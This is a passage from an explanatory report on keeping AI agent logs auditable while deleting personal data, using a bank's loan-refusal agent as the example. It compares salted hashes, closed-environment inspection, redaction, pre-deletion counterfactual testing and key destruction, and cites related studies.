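The EDPB's blockchain guidelines treat a salted hash as personal data while the original or the salt exists. They add that once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided that the hash function remains secure and the salt was well chosen and never leaked. They call such a record an "anonymised transaction" that has lost its meaning but still helps to verify other records. This implies that 9f2e can stop being personal data, but only after an effective deletion.

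The bank must also check the rest of the entry. If the refusal's confirmation number can be used to find the applicant's name in another database, the entry still concerns an identifiable person, even if the bank deletes the salt.

These guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them do not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, but their reasoning about hashes applies whoever runs the chain. The guidelines are stricter about public blockchains, where deletion is very difficult, and treat unsalted hashes there as generally insufficient. They also advise against recording personal data on a blockchain, even in hashed form, at least where erasure would be difficult. A bank that wants outside proof of its log's integrity should therefore publish only the single hash that represents the whole log.

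### Inspection in a closed environment

The bank could let auditors examine full records on computers it controls and take away only their findings. METR's investigators worked similarly at OpenAI. Auditors at the bank could restore the postcode, rerun the decision and leave with the number of refusals. They could answer all four questions as well as they can with the full record.

This method limits who sees the data, but the bank still holds all of it and must justify keeping it, so the method works best alongside a deletion date. The findings can also reveal personal data. A refusal rate for a postcode with only one applicant discloses that applicant's result, so someone has to check the figures before release. Outsiders cannot check the findings by repeating the work, so they have to trust the auditors.

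### Experiments on missing information

No published experiment seems to have measured how removing personal data from an agent's transcript affects a later replay. The closest studies either removed personal data and measured something else, or removed other information.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested whether an auditor could tell which of several agents had written each part of a text. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern called a watermark. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders had almost no effect on accuracy in most of the nine arrangements of four to six agents, and reduced it slightly in two arrangements with six agents. This is encouraging for reconstructing the sequence of events. But the method requires control over how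 the model chooses words, which a bank that rents its model may not have, and the researchers did not examine why any agent acted.

Removing more than names makes failures harder to diagnose. When Chen and colleagues withheld only the agents' inputs from a diagnostic method, it found the right step in 19% of cases, down from 30%, and the right agent in 56%, down from 66%. A bank that redacted a few names would probably lose much less accuracy, but one that kept only the agent's output would face this kind of loss.

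Selective rewriting can preserve more evidence. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) used a language model to rewrite transcripts so that they no longer revealed trade know-how, such as formulas and thresholds. Agents that learned from the original transcripts gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the improvement that the know-how would have given them, while agents that learned from the rewritten ones did no better than agents without transcripts. *RedAct* also reports that the rewriting preserved the evidence needed for an audit. The results might differ for personal data. Rewriting also changes the text the model would receive in a rerun, so a transcript that an auditor can use may still be unsuitable for testing what caused the model's action.

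The experiment most like the postcode test is in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small language model to predict whether an immune-cell receptor would bind to a protein fragment, using results from five analysis tools. The model scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, and it seemed to be using the biological evidence. But one tool's result included a file name containing a database code, and the codes happened to correlate with the right answers. When the researchers removed the codes everywhere and ran the same model again, its score fell to 0.50. It scored 0.82 when they removed the protein fragments' sequences instead.

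An investigator who received records without the codes could not have made this discovery. The codes looked like harmless labels, which a bank might redact first. The study covers one model and one task, and the model had learned the pattern from thousands of labelled examples. A general-purpose model not trained on the bank's past decisions would be less likely to give weight to an arbitrary file name. It could still give weight to a postcode, because a model can learn what postcodes imply from ordinary text.

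### Testing before deletion

The bank can avoid part of the loss by running its counterfactual tests while it still has the data and keeping only the results. For the loan refusal, it would store the model version, a description of each change, and the number of refusals in each set of reruns. The counts would still be personal data if the bank linked them to the application, but they would reveal far less than the form and the credit file.

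Before deleting the data, the bank has to decide how precise the results need to be. In the earlier example, 100 reruns with each postcode left the postcode's effect uncertain. If the bank had then deleted the data, it could not have run the thousands more needed for a clearer answer, or tested the postcode without the layoffs page. Testing every combination of the three factors would take 800 reruns per refusal, or 160,000 for a sample of 200. An applicant outside the sample could learn how the agent generally behaves, but not what caused their own refusal.

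The results also cover only the causes that someone thought to test. Suppose the bank tests the postcode, the layoffs page and the missed payment, then deletes the record. If a researcher finds a year later that the same model treats applicants differently according to their email provider, the bank would have no result for that cause and could no longer test it in this applicant's case.

Liu and colleagues offer a way to identify possible causes before choosing which tests to run. They trained a simple text classifier on each tool's results separately to see whether the text predicted the right answer. It scored 0.64 on the results containing the codes, but close to chance on all five tools' results combined, because the other text hid the pattern. A bank could search the form, the credit file and the web pages separately for text that predicts refusals, then use reruns to test whatever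 it finds, though this would still miss some causes. The researchers had more than 12,000 labelled cases, so a bank copying their method would have to hold many applicants' records at once.

Later auditors also have to trust the stored counts because they cannot repeat the tests. The bank could reduce this problem by letting an outside auditor choose the sample and watch the reruns in a closed environment.

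### Comparing the methods

For the loan agent, the bank could sensibly combine most of these methods. It would redact the workers' names at once, put salted commitments in the hash chain, and encrypt each applicant's full record with a separate key. It would tell refused applicants when it planned to destroy that key, and test a sample of decisions before then. It would postpone destroying the key if there were a complaint or incident, and auditors could examine the record in a closed environment. The table shows what each method preserves on its own, assuming that the original log was complete and that the bank keeps a basic list of events and permissions after deleting the rest. The entries for cause and reason also assume that the model is still available for any new reruns.

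| Method | Sequence | Authority | Cause | Reason | Privacy gain | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Yes | Mostly | Not for removed details | Only if the removed details are irrelevant | Permanently removes chosen details | The bank must choose before it knows what matters |
| Pseudonymisation | Yes | Mostly | While the list of codes exists | While the list exists | Most readers cannot see who is involved | The bank still holds personal data |
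| Short retention with holds | Yes | Mostly | Until deletion | Can be tested until deletion | Removes most undisputed records | Late complaints and slow-moving patterns |
| Encryption, then destruction of the key | Yes | Mostly | Until the key is destroyed | Can be tested until the key is destroyed | Makes every copy unreadable at once | Copied keys and future code-breaking |
| Salted commitments | Yes | Mostly | While the original data exist | Can be tested while the data exist | Allows deletion without breaking the chain | A commitment cannot replace deleted data |
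| Closed-environment inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can be tested | Fewer people see the data | The bank still holds everything |
| Testing before deletion | Yes | Mostly | Only for factors already tested | Only for explanations already tested | Replaces full records with counts | Nobody can repeat or extend the tests |
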